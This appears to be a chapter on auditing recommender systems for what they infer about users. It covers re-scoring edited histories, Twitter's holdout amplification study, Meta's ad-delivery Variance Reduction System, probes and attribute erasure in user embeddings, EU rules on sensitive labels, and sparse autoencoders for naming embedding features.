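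A stronger design gives the same person two feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' engagement-based Twitter timelines with their chronological ones. For each account, the researchers subtracted the number of its posts in the chronological timelines from the number in the engagement-based ones. Elon Musk had by far the largest increase, while news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological timelines. Since both timelines belonged to the same users, their tastes alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison can't show whether Musk's posts appeared more often because the model predicted that people would respond to them or because Twitter had a rule favouring him.

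### Re-scoring an edited history

An operator can make a far more precise change by deleting an event from a real user's history and running the model again, as in the earlier example of Maya's life insurance video. If h is the history, e is an event in it, and s(h) is the score that the model gives to a particular item, then

effect of e = s(h) − s(h without e)

Suppose Maya's history includes three videos about baby products. The operator might get these results for the predicted probability that she will finish the life insurance video:

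| Removed from Maya's history | Score of the life insurance video | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | – |
| Pram review | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Comparison of baby monitors | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Test of nappies | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Three cookery videos of the same age | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The three separate effects add up to 0.07, but removing all three videos together lowers the score by 0.25. Any two of them give the model almost as much information as all three, so removing one makes little difference. An operator that tested events only one at a time would conclude that baby products hardly mattered. The last row is a control, which shows that the score did not fall merely because the history became shorter.

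The operator therefore has to test groups of events, but there are too many groups to try them all. A history of 127 events, the most that X's small public model accepts, has 2¹²⁷ possible subsets, about 170 trillion trillion trillion. Someone has to choose which events to group. Grouping the pram, the monitor and the nappies is easy if they already suspect that Maya has a baby, but much harder if they don't know what they are looking for.

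Deleting an event from the history may not remove all of its influence. Phoenix's ranking model also receives a stored user embedding, and training may already have adjusted Maya's embedding in response to the same three videos, so the score of 0.05 could still reflect them. To remove their influence completely, the operator would have to retrain the model without those events, which takes far too much compute to do for each user. A small effect in a re-scoring test is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

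The test also doesn't show what would have happened if Maya had never watched the pram review. The app might have recommended different videos that night, and her responses to them would have changed the rest of her history. Re-scoring leaves the rest of her history as it is, so it measures only how much the model now relies on the videos being tested.

### Removing an input for everyone

An operator can also remove a kind of data, such as postcodes, from every user's input. It could blank the postcodes while the existing model runs, or train a new model without them. The two tests can give quite different results.

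Suppose an app shows advertisements for well-paid jobs to 12% of users in one ethnic group and 20% of users in another. When the operator blanks the postcodes, the gap falls from eight percentage points to two. When it trains a new model without postcodes, the gap is seven points. The existing model relied on postcodes, but a retrained model can produce nearly the same gap from other inputs. If the operator had run only the blanking test, it might have concluded that deleting postcodes would nearly close the gap.

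Companies more often run such tests to measure accuracy, as Meta did with its generative recommender. The results can show that an input improves the model's predictions, but not whether removing it would change any group's recommendations.

### Twitter's holdout experiment

A holdout experiment removes personalisation altogether for a random group of users. Twitter ran one for years, starting in 2016, when it began using machine learning to arrange the home timeline. It excluded a random 1% of its users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This control group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

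*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the control group with a sample of 4% of the remaining users, who had the personalised timeline unless they had opted out. It covered posts made between 1 April and 15 August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

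Their measure, the amplification ratio, compares the share of each group that saw at least one of a given set of posts. A post counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If R is the number of people in a group who saw one and N is the size of the group, then

amplification = (R / N with personalisation) ÷ (R / N without personalisation) − 1

Suppose 30,000 of 400,000 people with personalised timelines saw a party's posts one day, compared with 5,000 of 100,000 people in the control group. The shares are 7.5% and 5%, so the amplification is 50%.

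Personalisation increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, it increased the reach of the largest mainstream party of the right more than that of its counterpart on the left. In Canada it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the UK the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

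When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, they found no statistically significant link between party and amplification. This can happen because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and without personalisation the same 100 people see both politicians from a party. Personalisation doubles each politician's audience to 200. If the same 200 people see both of the first party's politicians, that party's reach grows by 100%. If the second party's politicians each reach a different 200 people, its reach grows from 100 to 400, or by 300%. The parties' amplification then differs even though all four politicians are amplified equally. Whether the feed favoured the right therefore depends partly on which measure one considers relevant.

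Personalisation still affected the control group indirectly. If someone with a personalised timeline saw a politician's post and shared it, a follower in the control group could see it too. Such sharing tends to make the two groups' timelines more alike, so the researchers thought they had probably underestimated the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had influenced the system it was measuring.

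When Twitter published the findings, it said that it had identified what was happening, but that explaining why was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". Parties may write different kinds of posts, their supporters may respond differently, or something in the system's design may have favoured one side. Comparing the whole system with no system cannot distinguish these explanations. To do that, Twitter would have had to change one part at a time, for example by lowering the weight for replies and checking whether the gap shrank.

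The study also didn't show that Twitter's model had inferred anyone's politics. Its researchers took the legislators' parties from public sources and didn't need to know how readers voted. A model that only predicted replies could have produced the same gap if posts from the right attracted more replies.

### Advertisements without targeted intent

Outsiders can run a cleaner test on advertising than on an ordinary feed, because an advertiser can change one element of an advertisement, keep the same intended audience, and get a report on who saw it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to test whether Facebook's own choice of who sees an advertisement could favour one gender or race when the advertiser had targeted everyone alike.

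The researchers gave Facebook the same target audience for each advertisement, but the advertisements reached different groups of people. Some advertisements for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers cautioned that these results described only their own advertisements, not how job or housing advertisements are delivered in general.

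In one experiment, researchers took photographs associated with men or women and made them more than 98% transparent in advertisements, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the picture. Facebook delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them couldn't explain the difference. Facebook's system had probably classified the pictures automatically and used that classification to decide who should see the advertisements.

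An advertiser's budget can also change who sees an advertisement. Identical advertisements reached audiences that were more than 55% male when their budgets were very low, and less than 45% male when their budgets were high. Advertisers compete in auctions for each viewer, and those with small budgets lose more of the auctions for viewers who cost more. A difference in how many men and women see an advertisement therefore does not by itself show that the model has inferred their gender, or even that it predicts different responses from men and women.

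### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The US government took up the same problem in housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected under the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled the same month. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System that would make the audience for each housing advertisement more representative. Meta did not admit the allegations, and the court made no finding of liability.

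Variance here has a special meaning. For each advertisement, Meta compares the racial groups' shares of its impressions, or showings, with their shares of all the advertising that the eligible audience had seen in the past 30 days. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose Black users account for 20% of impressions in the eligible audience but 35% of the impressions of an advertisement for a flat, while white users' share falls from 50% to 35%. Hispanic users account for 20% of both, and other users for 10% of both. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15, so Meta would have to move 15% of the advertisement's impressions from Black to white users to match the eligible audience. Meta makes the same calculation for men and women.

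Most users report their gender to Meta, but it has to estimate their race. It does this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their ZIP code. Suppose 40% of the people with a woman's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in her ZIP code. BISG multiplies the odds of 40 to 60 by five, which gives 200 to 60, or a 77% probability that she is Black. Meta's threshold is 50%, so it would count her as Black. Meta uses these proxies deliberately to measure disparities between groups, although they will misclassify some individuals.

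*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed the system, explains that Meta keeps neither reported nor inferred race in its user database, so the estimate is not attached to her account. A letter from the U.S. Attorney's Office (2023) confirms that the settlement limits the estimates to group totals. Meta also adds random noise to protect individuals.

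VRS changes who sees an advertisement by raising or lowering the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that decides whether to raise or lower the bid. The model receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the potential viewer, but no field for the viewer's race or gender. If it treats viewers from different racial groups differently, the embedding presumably carries information that correlates with race. But a uniform change in bids could also shift the audience, as the budget experiment showed, so the design alone doesn't prove that the embedding encodes race.

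The agreement specified what share of advertisements had to have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse reported these results for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Trait | Variance limit | Required share of advertisements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
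| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also exceeded all four targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. These results are from the fifth report, the latest listed in the Justice Department's case summary as updated in January 2025. The settlement ran until 27 June 2026.

Guidehouse calculated the same percentages as Meta, but it used totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms only Meta's arithmetic and doesn't show whether its estimates of race are accurate. Guidehouse also tested the method more broadly on synthetic data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold. It considered that threshold reasonable because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

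### An outside test of the correction

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with one in each pair labelled as a housing advertisement to switch VRS on. Real housing advertisements must always carry the label, so the researchers used advertisements for things like golf, hair products and university courses. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. They drew the target audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and used equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

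In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. With VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of the pairs. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than these figures suggest, because the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average audience of the advertisements that used VRS. But the change is also visible without that baseline. The audience for a hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

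When the same advertisement was labelled as one for jobs or credit, its audience was 55–60% Black. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to those categories, but in this test it had a much smaller effect on them than on housing.

On average, VRS also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. The official measure can fail to show this because it counts impressions instead of people. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, although far more men have seen it.

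### Traits and combinations outside the test

A test measures only the differences its designers chose. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that VRS covers race and gender but not traits such as disability or national origin. The government's complaint also mentioned familial status, which in US housing law includes having children. If Meta's system showed Maya fewer ads for flats because she had a baby, VRS would not measure that difference.

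VRS can also miss disparities across combinations of traits because it measures each trait separately. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of an eligible audience, and an advertisement gets 500 impressions among Black men and 500 among white women. Both variances are zero because half the impressions go to each race and half to each gender, even though no Black women or white men have seen the advertisement.

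Outsiders sometimes notice a problem that a company's own tests have missed. In 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and Twitter's automatic cropping tool cut out Obama. Twitter withdrew the tool after the example spread. According to AlgorithmWatch, later tests confirmed that the tool favoured certain skin tones and also found bias related to age and disability. Patterns in personalised feeds are harder to notice because each user sees only their own feed.

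Changing the inputs cannot fully separate even a well-chosen trait from its proxies. Re-scoring shows that Maya's baby videos raised the score for life insurance, but not whether the model represents parenthood or only links one video to another. To find out, the operator would have to change the model's representation of parenthood without changing her viewing history, which would first require establishing that such a representation exists.

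## Reading attributes from user embeddings with probes

An operator can use a probe to look for a representation of parenthood in user embeddings. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a user's embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the user is a parent.

### Fitting and testing a linear probe

Suppose 10,000 users have told the operator whether they had a baby in the past three months, and 200 of them did. The operator takes all their embeddings from the same snapshot of the model and sets half of the people aside for testing. On the other half, it fits

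p = sigmoid(w · u + b)

where u is a user's embedding, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The result, p, is the estimated probability that the user is a new parent. Fitting adjusts w and b until p tends to be high for the new parents and low for everyone else. The recommender itself does not change.

If each embedding has two numbers, the operator might get w = (3, 4) and b = −4. If Maya, the new parent, has the embedding (1, 0.5), the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and p is 0.73. A user at (0.5, 0) gets a total of −2.5 and a p of 0.08. The weights define a direction, and the further an embedding lies in that direction, the higher the probability.

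The operator then tests the probe on the people it set aside. Only 2% of them are new parents, so a majority guess of "no" for everyone would be right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the share of new parents that the probe identifies and the share of other people that it correctly rules out. The majority guess scores only 50% on this measure.

A second comparison uses shuffled labels. The operator hands out the same "yes" and "no" answers to the same people at random, then fits and tests the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* did this ten times and took the average (*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) probed language models for geography). Hewitt and Liang had introduced such control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), along with a measure called selectivity:

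selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe's balanced accuracy is 82% with the real labels and 50% with the shuffled ones, its selectivity is 32 percentage points.

Control tasks work a little differently for users than for words. Hewitt and Liang probed language models, where the same word can appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe can do well on the control task by memorising a random label for each word. Each user should appear in only one of the two sets, so memorising users' labels in training doesn't help on the test. If a probe beats chance on shuffled labels, the operator should look for a mistake, such as one person's embeddings from different days appearing in both sets.

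### Why a powerful probe proves less

A neural network probe can find patterns that a weighted sum would miss, but *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe may be able to learn any task. Even if Maya's embedding were only a compressed copy of her viewing history, a large probe trained on enough labelled users could learn that pram reviews and viewing at three in the morning suggest a newborn. The probe, rather than the recommender, would then have made the inference.

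Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural ones at a similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. On a harder grammatical task, the neural probes were more accurate. A linear probe gives an operator better evidence that the recommender already separates parents from other users. For a privacy test, the operator should also try the most powerful probe it can train, because someone who steals the embeddings could use any kind of model to identify parents.

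When a probe has low selectivity, researchers can't tell whether it relied on the relevant structure or on something else, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining AI models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The problem may be the assumption that a model's internal numbers cannot help a probe predict random labels, which is false if those numbers identify each word.

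### Gender in film and music recommenders

Gender is a convenient trait for such tests because several public datasets record it. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, showed that a recommender could infer gender accurately from film ratings alone, as long as a relatively small number of users disclosed theirs. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) report 80.2% accuracy for a logistic regression on the original ratings. For comparison, always guessing "man" would be right 72% of the time in MovieLens-1M, a widely used set of film ratings, because 4,331 of its 6,040 users are men.

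BlurMe tried to hide gender by adding ratings typical of the opposite gender to each profile. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried to remove it from the embeddings. They added a second network, called an adversary, that tried to predict gender from each embedding during training. The recommender learned to minimise

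recommendation loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the importance of hiding gender. The adversary's loss grows when it guesses badly, so training favours embeddings that are useful for recommendations but confuse the adversary. Afterwards the researchers froze the recommender and trained a fresh probe on its embeddings.

*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) edits embeddings after training, moving them a limited distance to reduce an estimate of how much they reveal about a trait. To remove several traits, it makes a separately edited copy of the embeddings for each one and combines the copies in a weighted average. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes the embeddings of men and women towards the same distribution during training.

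The table gives the balanced accuracy of a gender probe before and after removal. It also gives NDCG, a measure of how near the top of its list a recommender puts the items a user chose. The highest possible NDCG is 1, but the values are comparable only within a row because the studies measured it differently.

| Study | Data and recommender | Probe before | Probe after | NDCG before | NDCG after |
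|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganhör and colleagues | Films, MultVAE | 70.7% | 57.2% | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | Music, MultVAE | 71.7% | 60.9% | 0.211 | 0.206 |
| Feng and colleagues | Films, NCF | 74.9% | 50.0% | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Feng and colleagues | Music, LightGCN | 73.1% | 64.4% | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Yu and colleagues | Films, LightGCN | 71.3% | 51.2% | 0.046 | 0.045 |

On films, the newer methods reduced the probe's performance to about chance, while NDCG fell by 13% in Feng and colleagues' test and 2% in Yu and colleagues'. On music, Feng and colleagues' method did not reduce recommendation quality but left much of the gender signal in place. The drop in Ganhör and colleagues' film result came mostly from choosing a model late in training, because an ordinary model from the same stage scored 0.591, about the same as the one with gender removed.

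Cruder methods reduce recommendation quality far more. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, adding random noise to the embeddings reduced NDCG by 48% on average. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* reports a similar trade-off for an attacker who sees only the recommendations. Mixing in random films made gender harder to infer but made the lists less useful.

A recommender doesn't encode every trait. In one of Feng and colleagues' music datasets, the probe identified a listener's age group, out of three, only 33–34% of the time, no better than chance. In another, it was right 54–58% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that its own embeddings encode age because someone else's do.

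### Directions for subjective attributes

Whether a film is funny or violent is more subjective than whether Maya has a newborn. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for such subjective attributes with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a model's internal numbers that researchers find from examples with and without a concept. For instance, they used films that people had tagged "funny" to find a direction, then measured how far each film's embedding lay along it. The recommender had learned only from ratings, so a clear direction would suggest that it had learned something about humour from them.

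They distinguished two kinds of subjectivity. People can agree on what violence is but differ on how much of it makes a film "violent", or they can mean different things by the same word. For example, one user might call slapstick funny while another reserves the word for dry satire. The method can give these two users separate directions for "funny", so that a request for something funnier leads them to different films.

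The same problem arises in an audit for a trait such as loneliness. A probe trained on users' descriptions of themselves may find a different direction from a probe trained on a psychologist's ratings, and neither direction would be the only correct one.

Göpfert and colleagues reason that if a tag helps explain many users' preferences, the recommender will have learned a representation of it. If their method finds none, they conclude that the tag is of limited use for expressing preferences. An auditor should be more cautious, because a search can also fail when there are too few labels or when the model represents a trait in a way that no single direction captures.

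### Erasing a direction to test whether the model uses it

The original method for concept activation vectors also measured how much a concept matters to a model's output, such as how sensitive a "zebra" classification is to stripes. It calculated how the output changes as the model's internal numbers move slightly in the concept's direction. An operator can make a larger change by erasing the direction and ranking the videos again.

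In the example above, w = (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, c = (0.6, 0.8). To erase it from an embedding u, the operator calculates

u′ = u − (u · c)c

Maya's embedding is (1, 0.5), so u · c = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.4, −0.3). The scores for three videos change as follows.

| Video | Video embedding | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
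| Life insurance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Concert | (0.7, −0.2) | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Cookery | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The order is now reversed. Life insurance drops from first to last because its embedding lies mostly in the parenthood direction, while the cookery video's score stays the same because its embedding is at right angles to that direction. For a video with embedding v, the score falls by (u · c)(c · v). A trait can therefore be easy to read from users' embeddings and still have no effect on retrieval, if no video's embedding has a component in the trait's direction.

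The operator would run this test on many users and compare the results with those from erasing other directions that contribute as much to the users' embeddings, since erasing almost any direction changes some scores. Even a large effect would not prove that the model uses parenthood itself, because the same direction might represent being awake at three in the morning, which Maya shares with a night nurse.

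Even if erasing a trait from the stored embedding does not change the recommendations, the recommender may still use the trait. X's ranking model also receives the user's history, so it could reconstruct the trait from that. The operator would have to erase the trait inside the ranking model too. The removal studies do not show whether their recommenders used gender, because they measured how well a probe could read gender and how good the recommendations were, but not whether the films recommended to men and women changed.

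### What an erasure can leave behind

Erasing one direction stops a linear probe from using it, but a nonlinear probe may still find the trait. Suppose that after an erasure, half of the new parents have embeddings of (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while the other users are split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe fitted to equal numbers from both groups would give everyone a probability of 0.5, because the average embedding is the same in each group. A probe that multiplied the two numbers would classify everyone correctly, since the product is 1 for every new parent and −1 for everyone else.

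Adversarial training can also leave information about an attribute in the embeddings. Ganhör and colleagues found that newly trained probes consistently did better than the adversary used in training, so the adversary had missed some of this information. In Feng and colleagues' tests on music listeners, an adversarial method raised a probe's balanced accuracy in predicting gender from 72% to 98% in one recommender. One possible explanation is that the method used each person's gender to decide how to move their embedding, and so encoded gender in a form that the adversary missed.

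Scores below chance also need careful interpretation. After Feng and colleagues' own method was applied, one type of classifier identified gender with a balanced accuracy of only 41%. Reversing its answers would raise that to 59%, so the target for a trait with two values is 50%, not the lowest possible score. But a score below chance can also be a side effect of the removal method. Suppose the method makes the average embeddings of all the men and all the women exactly equal. If the men in the training group lie slightly to one side of that average, the men in the test group must lie slightly to the other, so a classifier trained on the first group tends to misclassify the second.

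### How often the probe is right about a person

Even a good probe makes many mistakes about a rare trait, as the example of sexual orientation and Facebook Likes showed. Take one with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of new parents, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of other people unflagged. If 2% of users are new parents, 10,000 users would give these results:

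| | New parents | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 people the probe flags (15.5%) are new parents. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98.2% for half of the people flagged to be new parents. In a test group with equal numbers of new parents and other people, 90% of those flagged would be new parents, which would hide the problem.

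The probe still flags new parents nine times as often as other users, a difference that would be extremely unlikely by chance in a group of this size, so the embeddings do encode parenthood. It can also estimate how common the trait is among all users. If it flags 11.6% of them, the share of new parents is

(0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

which is the share flagged, minus the false-positive rate, divided by the difference between the two groups' rates. An operator could use this result to decide whether to investigate further, without ever calculating Maya's score.

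### Finding people whose trait is known

An operator needs to know the religion of some users to probe its embeddings for religion. The removal methods need the same kind of labels to determine which users' embeddings to bring closer together. A company that has avoided collecting sensitive data may therefore be the least able to find out what its model has learned about users' sensitive attributes.

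| Source of labels | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | The operator can study the same people over time | People who hide a trait are unlikely to join |
| Survey | The operator can invite a random sample of users | Many people will not answer, and some will lie |
| Estimated labels | They can cover almost everyone | Errors may follow the same proxies that the recommender relies on |

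The number of labeled users who have the trait matters more than the total number of labeled users. A panel of 10,000 with 200 new parents leaves 100 of them for testing if half are used for training. If the probe flags 90 of those 100, its true sensitivity is probably between about 84% and 96%. If the operator surveys a million users and 5% reply, the replies might include 1,000 new parents, which would give a more precise estimate. The operator must link the answers to users' accounts to train a probe, though an anonymous survey can still show how common a trait is.

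Researchers differ on how many users' traits they assume an attacker already knows. *FedAU2* (2025), another study of removing traits, tests an attacker who knows the trait for 20% of users, some of whom may have shared it voluntarily. Feng and colleagues train their attacker on 80% of users. Neither figure is realistic for a large platform, where even a small fraction of 1% could be a big sample.

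Estimated labels, such as Meta's estimates of race from surnames and ZIP codes, distort a probe's measured accuracy. If the two groups are equal in size and the labels are right for 80% of the people in each, a probe whose true accuracy is 90% will agree with the labels 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. This assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the probe's. If the labels and the probe both rely on language, their errors will tend to coincide, and the probe will appear more accurate than it is.

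### The legal room for sensitive labels in the EU

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, explicit consent can allow an operator to use sensitive labels from a panel or a survey. Estimated labels are harder to justify because the people concerned have not consented. The EU's top court held in the Meta case that Article 9's prohibition applies even if the information is wrong, so calling the labels guesses wouldn't help.

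Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act used to address this problem by letting providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU has replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The new article also covers companies that provide or use other AI systems, which would probably include recommenders of entertainment videos.

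The permission applies only if processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The operator must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, apply measures such as pseudonymisation, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describe detecting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for an exception. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for a strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope.

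An operator might rely on Article 4a to check whether job advertisements reach fewer Muslims than other users with similar qualifications. It would have a weaker case for estimating everyone's religion just to learn whether the embeddings encode it, because an encoded trait may not affect anyone's recommendations. The deletion condition could also prevent repeated audits, because the operator would need the labels again to fit a new probe after retraining its recommender. Other parties are also barred from accessing the data, which makes it difficult to give the labels to an outside auditor.

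Article 4a also states that it does not require operators of these other systems to look for bias. An operator can therefore lawfully decline to use this permission, and may then never learn whether its embeddings encode religion.

### Traits that nobody thought to test

An operator with consent, good labels and enough users still has to choose which traits to test, and a long list is likely to produce false alarms. If the operator tests 50 traits that the embeddings do not encode, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two or three. It can check these results on new users, but that will not reveal traits it left off the list.

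*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) describes a way to look for patterns that no one has named yet. An accurate probe for new parents, by contrast, could identify Maya as one without revealing that her embedding also encodes a gambling problem.

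## Splitting embeddings into named features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, can find patterns in user embeddings that nobody has thought to look for. It learns a long list of features from the embeddings alone and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. A language model can then suggest a name for each feature by comparing people who have it with people who don't. For Maya, the new parent, the features might be "baby products", "night-time viewing" and "live music", even if the operator has never asked anyone about children.

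### Why one embedding mixes several patterns

The method assumes that an embedding adds together several patterns of behaviour. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, by a team at Amazon, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a shop represents each product by a list of numbers, and each customer by the average of the products they bought. If 70% of a customer's purchases are typical of dog lovers and 30% are typical of new parents, the customer's embedding will be roughly

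u ≈ 0.7 × d(dog lover) + 0.3 × d(new parent)

where each d is the average embedding of purchases that fit the pattern. Random variation aside, this is exact if the embedding is an average. For a transformer it is only a plausible assumption, which researchers have to test.

The directions usually overlap, which is the superposition mentioned earlier. Coffee connoisseurs and home baristas, for example, buy many of the same things. This overlap makes a single direction misleading. Suppose the dog-lover direction is (1, 0) and the new-parent direction is (0.6, 0.8). A customer who has no baby and buys only dog food has the embedding (1, 0), but its dot product with the new-parent direction is still 0.6.

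The customer with the 70–30 mixture is at (0.88, 0.24). If cycling has the direction (0, 1), several combinations of the three patterns produce exactly that embedding:

| Dog lover | New parent | Cyclist | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.12 |

### How a sparse autoencoder picks a combination

The autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates a weight for each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from the weights:

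w = ReLU(Eu + b)

û = Dw

Here u is the original embedding, w is the list of feature weights and û is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts E, b and D. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The Amazon team used about four times as many features as the embedding had numbers, so that overlapping patterns could each have a separate feature.

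Training minimises

loss = ‖û − u‖² + λ Σ wⱼ

The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt embedding and the original. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the sum of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the weights and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt embedding. Training does not change the recommender.

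All three combinations in the table rebuild the embedding perfectly, so the choice depends only on the penalty, which is lowest for the correct one. For another customer, the penalty could be lowest for a wrong combination. If the recommender scales every embedding to length 1, as Phoenix does, a childless customer whose purchases are 79% dog products and 21% cycling gear would have the same embedding as the dog-loving parent. The autoencoder would give both the "new parent" feature, and nobody could tell them apart from their embeddings alone. Real embeddings have far more than two numbers, so exact matches like this are unlikely, but similar patterns can still be confused.

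### Naming the features

An autoencoder outputs numbered, unnamed features. To name a feature, the Amazon team gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, summaries of the histories of ten users with high weights for that feature and ten random users without it. The model returned a short name, such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", with a description and a confidence score. For shopping data, the team told the model not to make claims about brands or prices, because those embeddings recorded only which categories people bought from and roughly how often.

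Anyone with access can then search the embeddings in ordinary language. If an analyst types "new parents", a second language model scores every feature from 0 to 10 for relevance. The system keeps features that score at least 5 and ranks users by a weighted sum of those features.

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier trained a language model to describe embeddings directly. A fluent description of Maya's embedding might be right, but an auditor would need separate evidence to check it. A feature is easier to check because every user has a weight for it, so the auditor can see whether users with high weights fit its name.

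### Recovering known patterns from synthetic shoppers

Testing whether the features match real patterns requires users whose patterns are known, so the Amazon team invented 75 patterns, including "new parent" and "marathon runner", and gave each of 100,000 synthetic users between two and six of them. A language model wrote a purchase history for each user, with a median of about 55 orders, of which 5–20% were unrelated to the user's patterns. The team then trained a transformer on these histories and split its 256-number user embeddings into 300 features.

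A pattern counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns. The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare each user's recovered weights with the true ones.

| Method | Patterns recovered | Match with users' true weights |
|---|---|---|
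| Sparse autoencoder | 97% | 0.58 |
| Independent component analysis | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means encoding | 52% | 0.45 |
| Principal component analysis | 0% | 0.25 |
| Best linear fit to the true weights | – | 0.78 |

Independent component analysis searches for components that vary independently. K-means sorts users into clusters, and principal component analysis searches for perpendicular directions, which cannot match overlapping patterns.

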